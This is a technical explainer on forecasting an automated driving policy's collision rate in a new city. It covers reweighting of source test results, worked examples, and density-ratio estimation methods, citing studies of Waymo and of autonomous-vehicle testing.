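# Predicting a driving policy's collision rate in a domain where it has not been tested

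## The collision rate to be predicted and the data available

A driving policy is the trained system that turns what an automated vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration. How often it collides depends on how well it drives and where it drives, because cities differ in roads, traffic and weather. An operator typically has a long record of the policy's driving in a few places and little or none from the place where it plans to deploy the policy next. Predicting the collision rate there means combining that record with what the operator knows about the new place. One approach, which borrows from survey sampling and causal inference, reweights the old results to match the new place's mix of driving situations, then adds a correction term for any remaining mismatch.

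A robotaxi company needs such a prediction whenever it expands to a new city. Waymo (2026) announced in July that it would soon drive without a human specialist behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. The safety record it published two months later covers 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, but none in the four new cities.

Waymo uses a predicted collision rate when it decides whether to approve a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that the company reviews before approval. Under one of them, reviewers compare the predicted number of collisions per million miles, broken down by severity, with an adjusted benchmark for human drivers. The prediction combines observed collisions with simulated collisions and near misses from testing and past operation. When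 Waymo approves a release, it can also cap the fleet's mileage and divide that mileage among cities. The paper gives the example of two cities that are both within the approved range of rainfall but differ in risk because one gets more rain.

Expected collisions equal the rate times the miles, so if the true rate in the new city is three times the predicted one, the expected number of collisions under such a cap is also three times the predicted number. Waymo publishes no numerical targets, and the criterion doesn't specify how to use one city's rate to predict another's.

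### Policy, scenario and domain

The policy $\pi$ is fixed, meaning that the same software runs on the same vehicle, with no retraining between the test and the prediction. A scenario is one bounded stretch of driving, described by its road, its traffic and its starting conditions. We call this description $x$, and it does not include what the policy goes on to do. In the experiments in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026), for example, a scenario lasts nine seconds and consists of a piece of map and each vehicle's starting state and destination.

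Wang and colleagues model a city as a probability distribution over such scenarios, and a dataset or a simulator can be modeled the same way. The source domain, $P$, is the distribution of scenarios in which the policy has been tested and the outcomes recorded. The target domain, $Q$, is the distribution in which the collision rate is to be predicted.

Let $Y$ be the number of collisions in a scenario, nearly always 0 or 1. The same starting conditions can end differently, because other drivers vary and sensors are noisy, so each description has an expected outcome, $m_P(x)$ in the source and $m_Q(x)$ in the target. The collision rate of a domain is the average of these expected outcomes over its scenarios:

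$$R_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[m_P(x)], \qquad R_Q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[m_Q(x)].$$

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets up nearly the same problem for any bounded measure of a drive, though its road data record uncomfortable driving rather than collisions. The test record provides an estimate of $R_P$, but the quantity wanted is $R_Q$.

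### A numerical example

Suppose a policy has driven 10,000 source scenarios of three types. In car-following, it keeps its distance behind another vehicle. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into its lane just ahead of it. In an unprotected left turn, it turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. The target domain has the same three types in different proportions.

| Scenario type | Source scenarios | Collisions | Collisions per scenario | Share of source | Share of target |
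|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | 8,000 | 4 | 0.0005 | 80% | 50% |
| Cut-in | 1,500 | 6 | 0.0040 | 15% | 30% |
| Unprotected left turn | 500 | 10 | 0.0200 | 5% | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 20 | 0.0020 | 100% | 100% |

The tempting forecast for the target is 0.0020. To see what is wrong with it, write $p_k$ and $q_k$ for the shares of type $k$ in source and target, and split the difference between the two rates:

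$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, m_{P,k} + \sum_k q_k\,(m_{Q,k} - m_{P,k}).$$

The sum on the left comes from the change in the mix of scenario types, and the sum on the right from any change in how the policy performs within a type. We assume conditional invariance, which means that scenarios with the same description have the same expected outcome in both domains. The right-hand sum is then zero.

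The change in scenario mix still raises the collision rate. Less car-following lowers it by 0.00015, more cut-ins raise it by 0.0006, and more left turns raise it by 0.0030. The target rate is therefore 0.00345 higher than the source rate, or 0.00545, which is also the result reweighting will give. Using the source rate of 0.0020 for the target understates the rate by a factor of 2.7, even though the policy is no worse at any type of scenario. Most of the error comes from left turns, which made up only one in twenty source scenarios.

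The forecast can also be too high, as when a policy tested mostly on hard junctions is moved to a town of wide, quiet roads. The source domain's collision rate applies to the new domain only if the types of situation that become more common there are, on average, as dangerous as those they replace.

The mix of scenarios on real roads varies, and it varies more between regions than between weeks. Lu and colleagues held the software version fixed and trained a classifier to tell which of two sets of road-test recordings a scenario came from. The classifier was right 53.3 percent of the time, barely better than chance, when the sets came from different weeks in one region, and 66.5 percent of the time when they came from different regions in the same week.

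### Per scenario and per mile

Operators and insurers usually count collisions per mile. If $D$ is the distance driven in a scenario, this rate is the expected number of collisions divided by the expected distance, $\mathbb{E}_Q[Y]/\mathbb{E}_Q[D]$. Averaging each scenario's collisions per mile gives a different quantity, because it weights short and long scenarios equally.

The choice of unit can change the size of the gap between two domains. If car-following scenarios in the example average 0.2 miles, cut-ins 0.1 and left turns 0.05, the source has 0.0113 collisions per mile and the target 0.0389. The ratio is about 3.5 per mile, compared with 2.7 per scenario, because the target's scenarios are shorter on average as well as more dangerous.

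These rates are invented for easy arithmetic and are far higher than a commercial fleet's. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, divided Waymo's crash reports to the US road-safety regulator by estimated miles and got 5.59 per million miles across four cities. The example's source rate is about 2,000 times higher.

A collision rate also needs a definition of the event being counted. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's rate of crashes with an injury as 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. For serious injuries or deaths, Waymo lists a rate of 0.02. Both Waymo rates cover only one company's vehicles, and a forecast for one kind of event cannot be checked against the rate of another.

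The miles can be as uncertain as the crashes. Jang's rates by city range from 2.90 in Phoenix to 10.15 in Austin, but he had to estimate each city's miles from its share of all driving up to December 2025. For Austin, this gives 7.3 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The same share puts Austin's total at about 10.8 million miles by the end of 2025, but Waymo counted 21.1 million by June 2026, so Austin gained about 10 million miles in half a year. The 7.3 million estimate is therefore probably too low, which would make Austin's rate too high.

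The policy's advantage over human drivers also varies by city, so carrying over that advantage instead of the collision rate does not avoid the problem. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but 35 percent below it in San Francisco.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

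In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded sensor data and plans a path, and the tester compares the plan with what the human driver did or with where other road users went. The plan doesn't move the vehicle, so it has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the vehicle, which changes what it senses next, and other road users can respond. Driving on a road is closed-loop, and simulated driving can be too.

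In many simulators, the policy controls its own vehicle while everyone else retraces a recorded path. If the policy brakes for a merging truck where the human driver did not, the recorded car behind won't react and can hit it. The test then counts a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. The test can also miss a collision. A recorded pedestrian who stepped back because the original car did not slow will step back again, however the policy behaves. Lu and colleagues point out that replay stops being interactive once the tested vehicle departs from the recorded path.

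The collision rate is a closed-loop quantity, so $Y$ has to come from closed-loop driving. Weights can change how much each source outcome counts, but they cannot turn a planning error on recorded frames into a collision. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt even the policy rankings based on such errors. It compares the ranks of six released policies on two public benchmarks, one of which measures open-loop error, with their behaviour near pedestrians at another site. No rank correlation exceeded 0.43 in absolute value. Six policies are few for estimating a correlation, and the behaviour at the new site was also measured from planned paths, so the result is evidence about benchmark scores more than about collisions.

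### What the operator knows about the target

"Unseen" can mean three quite different things, and they permit different estimators.

**Target scenarios only.** Human drivers in sensor-equipped cars have recorded the new city, but the policy has never driven there. The operator has descriptions $x$ from $Q$ and no outcomes. This is the position in the numerical example, where the target shares are known. It permits three estimators:

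- a weighted average of the source outcomes, in which each scenario counts in proportion to how much more common it is in the target;
- an outcome model, meaning a function fitted to source results that predicts the collision probability from $x$, averaged over the target scenarios;
- a doubly robust estimator, which combines the two and is unbiased in the limit if either the weights or the model is right.

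All three assume conditional invariance, which target descriptions cannot confirm, however many there are. The weighted average also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of scenario found in the target must occur in the source.

The descriptions must also mean the same thing in both domains. Lu and colleagues compute theirs from the whole recorded drive, including the test vehicle's motion, which is reasonable when the same policy drives in both domains. If humans drove in the target domain, a difference in the descriptions could reflect the driver rather than the city, so $x$ must include only what the vehicle's driving did not affect.

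A variant of this approach needs no recordings. Wang and colleagues generate scenarios for a new city from its lane map, speed limits and traffic density. They use these scenarios to retrain a policy, which requires only plausible starting positions. Forecasting the policy's collision rate would also require accurate frequencies for manoeuvres such as left turns, because any error in those frequencies would directly affect the predicted rate.

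**A few target outcomes** are available when the policy has driven a limited number of scenarios in the new city, usually with a specialist on board. The operator can still use all the estimators above, and can now measure how much the target outcomes differ on average from their predictions and add that difference as a correction term. It can also average the target outcomes directly, but a small pilot alone gives an imprecise estimate. In the example, 200 target scenarios would produce no collisions about a third of the time.

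Waymo's expansions appear to fall into this category. In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), about its move into Miami and four other cities, Waymo says it compares its driving in each new city with a "proven baseline" and looks for local peculiarities before refining the software. If the refinement changes the policy, the outcomes recorded before it are, strictly, those of a different policy.

Without scenarios from the target, the operator cannot reweight its existing data to match the target or average an outcome model over target scenarios. It can still compute bounds. In the example, every possible mix of the three scenario types gives a rate between 0.0005 and 0.0200, a fortyfold range, assuming that the target has no fourth type and that conditional invariance holds. Alternatively, the operator can treat the new city as a draw from the same population as the cities where the policy has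 already driven, and report the spread of collision rates across those cities.

Jang's method is close to this second one, but he also uses public data on roads, population and human crashes to judge which cities are similar. His 95 percent interval is 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. Before any outcomes in Denver are known, his median for the city is 0.98. A hypothetical first million miles there would lower it to 0.65 if there were no crashes and raise it to 1.76 if there were three.

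The width of the intervals is more believable than their centres. His medians for Denver, Miami and Boston are between 0.68 and 1.18, below the rate of every city he had data for. The figures for these new cities probably leave out the effect of the software version, because the model's baseline is about 1.0 crash per million miles and its effect for the dominant version multiplies that by about six. An insurer who priced Denver at the median would be assuming a much safer driving policy than the one that produced the data.

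## Reweighting source scenarios to match the target domain

Computing the weighted average of source outcomes requires no target data beyond the target's mix of scenarios. In the earlier example, left turns make up 5 percent of the source and 20 percent of the target, so each source left turn counts four times. A short identity justifies this weighting if overlap and conditional invariance both hold.

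### The identity and its two conditions

Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of scenario descriptions in the source and the target. For a finite list of scenario types, the densities are the shares $p_k$ and $q_k$ of each type $k$. The importance weight is the ratio $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$.

Overlap means that any set of scenarios with probability zero in the source also has probability zero in the target:

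$$P(A) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; Q(A) = 0 \quad \text{for every set } A.$$

Conditional invariance sets the two expected outcomes equal:

$$m_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_Q[Y \mid x] = m_Q(x) \quad \text{for almost every } x \text{ in the target}.$$

The target rate then turns into an average over the source:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_Q &= \int m_Q(x)\, q(x)\, dx && \text{(definition)} \\
&= \int m_P(x)\, q(x)\, dx && \text{(conditional invariance)} \\
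&= \int w(x)\, m_P(x)\, p(x)\, dx && \text{(overlap)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}_P[\,w(x)\, Y\,] && \text{(averaging over outcomes with the same } x\text{)}
\end{aligned}$$

Conditional invariance lets us replace the expected outcome in the target, which nobody has observed, with the expected outcome in the source, which we can estimate from the source record. The next line multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, which requires $p(x)$ to be above zero wherever the target has scenarios. In the last line, scenarios with the same description have the same weight, so averaging $wY$ over them gives $w\,m_P$. Lu and colleagues prove the same identity for descriptions that a neural network extracts from road-test recordings.

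Conditional invariance concerns only the expected outcome. Collisions may involve trams in the target and cars in the source, as long as the expected number is the same. But the condition has to hold for the specific event being forecast. If traffic in the target is faster, the policy might collide equally often but injure more people, so reweighting would predict the collision rate correctly but underestimate injuries.

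Whether the condition holds also depends on how much detail $x$ contains. Suppose half of the 500 left turns in the earlier example crossed fast traffic, with 8 collisions, and half crossed slow traffic, with 2. If the policy has the same collision rate for each kind of left turn in the target, but three quarters of the left turns there cross fast traffic, its overall collision rate for left turns is 0.026, compared with 0.020 in the source. Conditional invariance therefore fails when $x$ records only "left turn". Adding traffic speed to $x$ restores it. The weights become 6 for fast traffic and 2 for slow, instead of 4 for both, and the estimate for the whole target rises from 0.00545 to 0.00665.

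A more detailed scenario description makes conditional invariance more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy. If the description included the city's name, no source scenario would match any target scenario. If it included nothing, every weight would be 1 and the estimate would be the source domain's collision rate.

### The reweighted example

With the original three types, the weights are the target shares divided by the source shares:

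| Scenario type | Weight | Collisions | Weighted collisions | Collisions per scenario × target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.0005 × 0.50 = 0.00025 |
| Cut-in | 0.30 / 0.15 = 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.0040 × 0.30 = 0.00120 |
| Unprotected left turn | 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.0200 × 0.20 = 0.00400 |
| All | | 20 | 54.5 | 0.00545 |

The reweighted estimate is the number of weighted collisions per source scenario:

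$$\frac{4 \times 0.625 + 6 \times 2 + 10 \times 4}{10{,}000} = 0.00545.$$

The last column reaches the same figure by multiplying each type's collision rate by its share of the target. The two calculations always agree. If type $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ source scenarios and $c_k$ collisions, its source share is $n_k/n$, and

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{q_k}{n_k/n}\, c_k = \sum_k q_k\, \frac{c_k}{n_k}.$$

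Writing the estimate with weights is still useful because it also works when $x$ is continuous and no two scenarios are exactly alike.

Safety engineers call the frequency of a scenario category in the target domain its exposure. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023), which concerns the UN regulation for automated lane keeping, defines exposure as the expected number of encounters per hour of driving and estimates it by counting matching scenarios in recorded data. Multiplying each category's exposure in a new city by the policy's collision rate per encounter in that category, then adding up the results, would give collisions per hour. The paper allows a scenario to belong to several categories, but for this sum each scenario must belong to exactly one, or its collisions will be counted more than once.

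The operator must weight the distances as well as the collisions to get a rate per mile, $\sum_i w_i Y_i / \sum_i w_i D_i$. With the distances assumed earlier, 54.5 weighted collisions over 1,400 weighted miles again give the target's rate of 0.0389 collisions per mile. Dividing the weighted collisions by the 1,775 miles actually driven would give 0.0307, which is not the rate in either domain.

Left turns contribute 40 of the 54.5 weighted collisions, so nearly three quarters of the estimate depends on ten left-turn collisions. If one more left turn had ended in a collision, the estimate would be 7 percent higher, compared with about 1 percent for one more collision in car-following.

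### Plain and self-normalised estimators

The plain estimator divides the weighted collisions by the number of scenarios. The self-normalised estimator divides them by the total weight:

$$\hat R_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i Y_i, \qquad \hat R_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i Y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

In the example, the two estimates are identical because the source shares came from the same 10,000 scenarios, so the weights add up to exactly 10,000. If the operator takes the shares from elsewhere, such as a fitted density, the total weight varies from sample to sample and the estimates differ.

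The plain estimator is unbiased at any sample size because, by the identity, every term $w_i Y_i$ has expectation $R_Q$. But the weights must be on the right scale, since doubling every weight doubles the estimate. The self-normalised estimate doesn't change, because any common factor cancels. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, motivates the self-normalised version by noting that we can often compute the target density only up to an unknown constant factor. Weights that a classifier learns from recordings can contain such a factor too.

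In exchange, the self-normalised estimator has a small bias, because the expectation of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expectations. To first order the bias is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[w^2\,(Y - R_Q)\right],$$

which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The standard error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and so, as Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, point out, the squared bias becomes negligible next to the variance. In the example, if the 10,000 scenarios are independent draws from the source, the bias is about −0.0000009. The standard error is 0.0014, more than a thousand times larger.

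The variances, multiplied by $n$, are

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[(wY - R_Q)^2\right] \ \text{(plain)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[w^2 (Y - R_Q)^2\right] \ \text{(self-normalised, for large } n\text{)}.$$

For the example, these come to 0.0185 and 0.0184. The difference is tiny because collisions are rare, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from which scenarios happened to end in a collision and very little from the total weight. The choice of estimator matters much more for a common outcome. If the operator used the same weights to estimate the share of scenarios without a collision, the plain estimator's standard error would be 0.0084, six times that of the self-normalised estimator, and its estimate could exceed 100 percent.

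The two estimators also need different overlap between source and target. Owen shows that the plain estimator needs source data only where the outcome can be nonzero, while the self-normalised one needs them everywhere that the target has scenarios. Suppose a fifth of the target scenarios involve waiting in a stationary queue, where the policy never collides, and the source has no such scenarios. The plain estimator is still right on average, but the self-normalised one leaves out the queues and comes out 25 percent too high. An operator can rarely make use of the weaker condition in practice, because without source scenarios of that type it has no record showing that the policy never collides in them.

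#### When the weights are unstable

Both estimators become unreliable when a few scenarios have very large weights. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, bound the error for bounded outcomes using the average squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$, which is 1 when the source and target have the same mix. In the example it is about 1.7, but the variance of the collision estimate is 3.4 times what the same number of target scenarios would give, because the collisions are concentrated in the types with the largest weights.

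The weights can be very large even when overlap holds. Suppose two cities differ only in the speed of oncoming traffic, which is normally distributed with the same mean in both. Every speed then has positive density in both cities, so overlap holds. The weights have an upper limit if speeds vary more in the source than in the target, but grow without limit towards the extremes if speeds vary less. A calculation by Deligiannidis and colleagues for normal distributions implies that the average squared weight is infinite once the source variance is half the target's or less. More data from such a source would still bring the estimate closer to the truth, but slowly, and with large jumps whenever a rare, heavily weighted scenario ended in a collision.

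Weights also become more uneven when they depend on many variables. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, estimates the chance that a ten-task software project runs past 70 days. He simulates the project with every task's average duration multiplied by four, then reweights the results to match the original durations. Out of 10,000 simulated projects, one had 43 percent of the total weight. Changing the durations of only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. The equivalent for driving is to leave out of $x$ anything that differs between the cities but does not affect collisions, such as the colour of the buildings. Including it makes the weights more variable without removing any bias.

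Reweighting is therefore not always an improvement on the source rate. The source rate has a bias of $R_P - R_Q$, which no amount of source data will reduce, but its variance is smaller. Lu and colleagues show that, with correct weights, the self-normalised estimate has the smaller mean squared error roughly when

$$(R_P - R_Q)^2 > \frac{\sigma_{\text{SN}}^2 - \sigma_P^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{SN}}^2$ is the self-normalised variance above and $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance of the unweighted outcome. In the example, $\sigma_{\text{SN}}^2$ is about nine times $\sigma_P^2$, and reweighting wins once there are more than about 1,400 source scenarios. For a policy that collides a thousand times less often in every type of scenario, the break-even point would be about a thousand times higher.

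### Origins in survey sampling and covariate shift

Pollsters do the same arithmetic when a sample contains too few young people. They sort respondents into age groups and weight each group to match its share in the census. In the driving example, scenario types correspond to age groups and the target domain to the census. Survey statisticians have also long used the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, which weights each respondent by the inverse of the probability of sampling that person. It is unbiased for the same reason as the plain estimator. Importance sampling, which Agapiou and colleagues trace to the early 1950s, came into use in computer simulation to reduce the variance of estimates from random draws.

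In machine learning, the usual reference is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, but the relation between input and output stays the same. This unchanged relation is a somewhat stronger form of conditional invariance, since it covers the whole distribution of the output and not just its mean. Shimodaira weighted each training example by the ratio of the two input densities when fitting a model. Later researchers applied the same weights to cross-validation, which measures a model's error on held-out examples and is closer than model fitting to measuring a driving policy's collision rate.

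When fitting a model, the weights matter only if the model is too simple to represent the true relation. Otherwise, unweighted fitting will find that relation given enough data. But a collision rate is an average over scenarios, so it depends on their mix. Even with the exact collision probability of every scenario type, we would still need each type's share of the target domain to compute the rate there.

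### Choosing scenarios to simulate and correcting an existing record

Importance sampling has a second use in testing automated vehicles, which is easy to confuse with reweighting to a target domain because the formula is the same. In this second use, the tester simulates scenarios chosen to produce more collisions, then reweights the results to represent ordinary traffic.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) reweighted simulated highway drives in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They fitted a model of normal traffic to recordings from the US Department of Transportation, then used an algorithm that repeatedly shifted the simulated traffic towards more dangerous situations. They weighted each simulated drive by its probability density under normal traffic divided by its density under the shifted traffic. The method needed 2 to 20 times less simulation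 than sampling directly from normal traffic.

In this use, the tester designs the source distribution and so can compute the weights. An operator with an existing road-test record has to accept the scenario mix it got and usually has to estimate the weights. Dangerous scenarios also tend to have weights above 1 in the operator's record but below 1 in the tester's simulations, because the tester deliberately simulates too many of them. In the earlier example, the source had too few left turns, so each one has a weight of 4.

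If the operator in that example could choose its 10,000 scenarios by type, it would estimate the target rate most precisely with about 19 percent car-following, 32 percent cut-ins and 48 percent left turns, which is a more dangerous mix than either the source or the target. Each left turn would then have a weight of about 0.4, and the standard error would be 0.0006 instead of 0.0014.

O'Kelly and colleagues estimate the probability of a dangerous event under the highway traffic they modelled, and they acknowledge that this probability is meaningful only to the extent that the traffic model can be estimated. Simulating more efficiently does not make the result apply to another city. To forecast for another place, a tester would have to replace the traffic model with one of that place, or apply a second set of weights. The unweighted collision rate from such a simulation does not describe any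 real traffic either. An operator who wants to reuse the simulated drives should treat the distribution they were drawn from, $r(x)$, as the source and weight them by $q(x)/r(x)$.

### Weights on scenarios and weights on actions

Off-policy evaluation is a set of methods for judging a new policy from the recorded decisions of an old one. *Self normalized off policy estimators for ranking* describes the version in which the policy ranks items for users. The evaluator reweights the logged rewards using the probabilities of the logged actions under the two policies. Predicting a collision rate in an untested domain differs in that the policy is fixed and the scenarios change.

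Writing out the probability of a whole drive makes the difference clear. Let $s_t$ be the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the policy's action, and $T$ the probability of the next situation given both. The probability of a particular drive in the source is

$$p(x)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The weight for a drive is its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. When the same policy drives in both domains, the $\pi$ terms cancel. If other road users respond in the same way in both, the $T$ terms cancel too, leaving $q(x)/p(x)$. If they respond differently, $q(x)/p(x)$ is still the right weight as long as the expected number of collisions for each description is unchanged, which is all that conditional invariance requires.

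A scenario weight is a single ratio, however long the drive lasts. In off-policy evaluation, the scenarios and traffic stay the same while the policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, and the weight is $\prod_t \pi'(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, with one factor for every decision. A nine-second scenario with ten decisions per second has 90 factors. If the new policy were 10 percent more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, the weight would be over 5,000, and if it were 10 percent less likely, the weight would be below 0.0001.

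Action weights also require the old policy to choose its actions with some randomness. If it always brakes in a given situation, its record doesn't show what would have happened if it had swerved. Scenario weights don't need the policy's action probabilities, so the operator can treat the policy as a black box.

Scenario weights do not account for a software update. If the operator changes the policy after the source tests, reweighting the old results predicts how often the old policy would collide in the new city. To predict the new policy's collision rate, the operator would need either to multiply the scenario weights by weights that correct for the policy change, or to run the updated policy through the source scenarios again, most likely in simulation, and reweight the new outcomes.

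## Estimating the weights from driving recordings

The worked example took the target's shares of car-following, cut-ins and left turns as given. In practice, an operator must estimate the weights from recordings of the two domains, and any error in the weights carries over into the forecast.

### Why dividing two fitted densities fails

A scenario with many vehicles has too many variables for the weights to be estimated by fitting one density to the source recordings and another to the target recordings, then dividing. The model that Lu and colleagues trained accepts up to 128 road users, whose starting positions, headings and speeds alone come to 512 numbers. Splitting just ten of those numbers into three ranges each produces 59,049 cells, nearly six for every scenario in a record of 10,000, so most cells would be empty. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness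 Metric* (2022) also explains that a density fitted to recorded scenarios is hard to estimate with too many parameters, but that using too few oversimplifies the driving.

Dividing the density estimates then magnifies their errors. Huang, Smola and colleagues point out in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* that a small error in the source density can produce a very large weight. Suppose a scenario type makes up 1 percent of the source and 4 percent of the target, so its true weight is 4. Underestimating its source share by half a percentage point doubles the weight to 8. For a type that makes up half of the source, the same error changes the weight by only 1 percent. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012) say in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* that the two-step method does poorly in practice.

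The ratio can be much simpler than either density, as *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) notes. Each city's density is a complicated function of hundreds of variables. But if two cities have the same kind of traffic within each of the three scenario types and differ only in the mix of types, the ratio of their densities takes only the values 0.625, 2 and 4.

### Counting scenarios by category

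When the operator can sort scenarios into categories, counting the recorded scenarios in each category is enough to estimate the weights. Each weight is still the ratio of shares, $\hat w_k = \hat q_k/\hat p_k$, with both shares now computed from these counts.

The target sample does not need to be large. With 200 target recordings, the estimated share of left turns has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so the weight of 4 could easily come out as 3 or 5. This error raises the standard error of the collision forecast by only about 7 percent, because most of the forecast's uncertainty comes from the small number of collisions in the source data.

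Counting becomes unworkable when the operator adds many attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 categories, and a category with target scenarios but no source scenarios has no usable weight. The remaining methods avoid this problem by giving similar scenarios similar weights.

### Fitting the ratio directly

Kernel mean matching, the method that Huang and colleagues introduced, sets one weight $\beta_i$ for each of the $n_P$ source scenarios so that the weighted source has nearly the same average features as the target. The features come from a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two scenarios are. The weights solve

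$$\min_\beta\; \tfrac12 \beta^\top K\beta - \kappa^\top\beta \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\beta_i\le B,\qquad \Big|\sum_i\beta_i-n_P\Big|\le n_P\,\epsilon .$$

Here $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between source scenarios $i$ and $j$, and $\kappa_i$ is $n_P$ times the average similarity of source scenario $i$ to the target scenarios. The first term keeps near-identical source scenarios from all receiving large weights. The second term raises the weight of a source scenario that resembles many target scenarios. The constraints cap each weight at $B$ and keep the average weight near 1.

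Weighting needs far more data when the two domains are very different. Huang and colleagues' error bound depends on $B^2/n_P$, where $B$ is the largest weight and $n_P$ is the number of source scenarios. With a largest weight of 10, 10,000 scenarios therefore give the same value as 100 scenarios with a largest weight of 1. In their experiments, which used the weights to train predictors on deliberately biased samples, weighting always beat no weighting, and it was the most accurate of the methods compared in 13 of 23 benchmark experiments.

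KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a function $r(x)$ instead of separate weights. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, choose $r$ so that the reweighted source density $r(x)p(x)$ is as close as possible to $q(x)$. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,rp)=\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log r(x)].$$

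Only the last term depends on $r$. The operator therefore maximises the average of $\log r$ over the target recordings, while requiring $r$ to average 1 over the source recordings. Without that requirement, the operator could increase the average of $\log r$ without limit by making $r$ larger everywhere.

Least-squares importance fitting minimises the squared error of the weights over the source:

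$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(r-w)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\mathbb{E}_P[w^2].$$

The middle term uses $\mathbb{E}_P[wr]=\mathbb{E}_Q[r]$, the change-of-measure identity again. The last term does not depend on $r$, and recordings can estimate the other two. If $r$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, $r(x)=\alpha^\top\phi(x)$, then minimising the sample version with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients gives

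$$\hat\alpha=(\hat H+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat h,$$

where $\hat H$ is the source average of $\phi\phi^\top$ and $\hat h$ the target average of $\phi$. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, emphasise that this closed-form solution makes the method fast. Some fitted weights can come out negative, and the usual remedy is to set them to zero.

If the only features are indicators of scenario categories, KLIEP and unpenalised least squares both give the counting estimate $\hat q_k/\hat p_k$ exactly. Kernel mean matching gives the same average weight within each category, as long as its constraints allow an exact match. The three methods differ when the features are continuous, such as speeds and gaps, because each shares information between similar scenarios differently. Least squares also averages its errors over the source, while KLIEP averages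 over the target. In the example, left turns make up 5 percent of the source and 20 percent of the target.

The user must decide how similar two scenarios have to be to share information, which for a Gaussian kernel means choosing its width. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), an application to Japanese labour data, reports that there is no known way to choose the width for kernel mean matching. For KLIEP, the user can compare widths by cross-validation. Choosing the width well doesn't help much when the two domains are far apart, because samples from one contain little information about the other. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) describes methods that handle this case by using a series of intermediate distributions between the two.

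### Odds from a classifier

An operator can also obtain weights by training a classifier to tell target scenarios from source scenarios. It pools $n_P$ source scenarios, labelled 0, with $n_Q$ target scenarios, labelled 1. Among pooled scenarios with description $x$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is 1:

$$\eta(x)=\frac{n_Q\,q(x)}{n_P\,p(x)+n_Q\,q(x)}.$$

Dividing by $1-\eta(x)$ removes the shared denominator, so the odds are

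$$\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}=\frac{n_Q}{n_P}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n_P}{n_Q}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}.$$

The factor $n_P/n_Q$ corrects for unequal sample sizes. Suppose the operator pools the 10,000 source scenarios with 2,000 from the target. The pool contains 500 source left turns and about 400 target left turns, so $\eta=4/9$ and the odds are 0.8. Multiplying by 5 gives the correct weight of 4. Without the factor, the plain estimate would be 0.00109 instead of 0.00545, while the self-normalised estimate would not change. If the operator balanced the two classes during training, the factor is already 1, and multiplying by 5 would make the weights five times too large.

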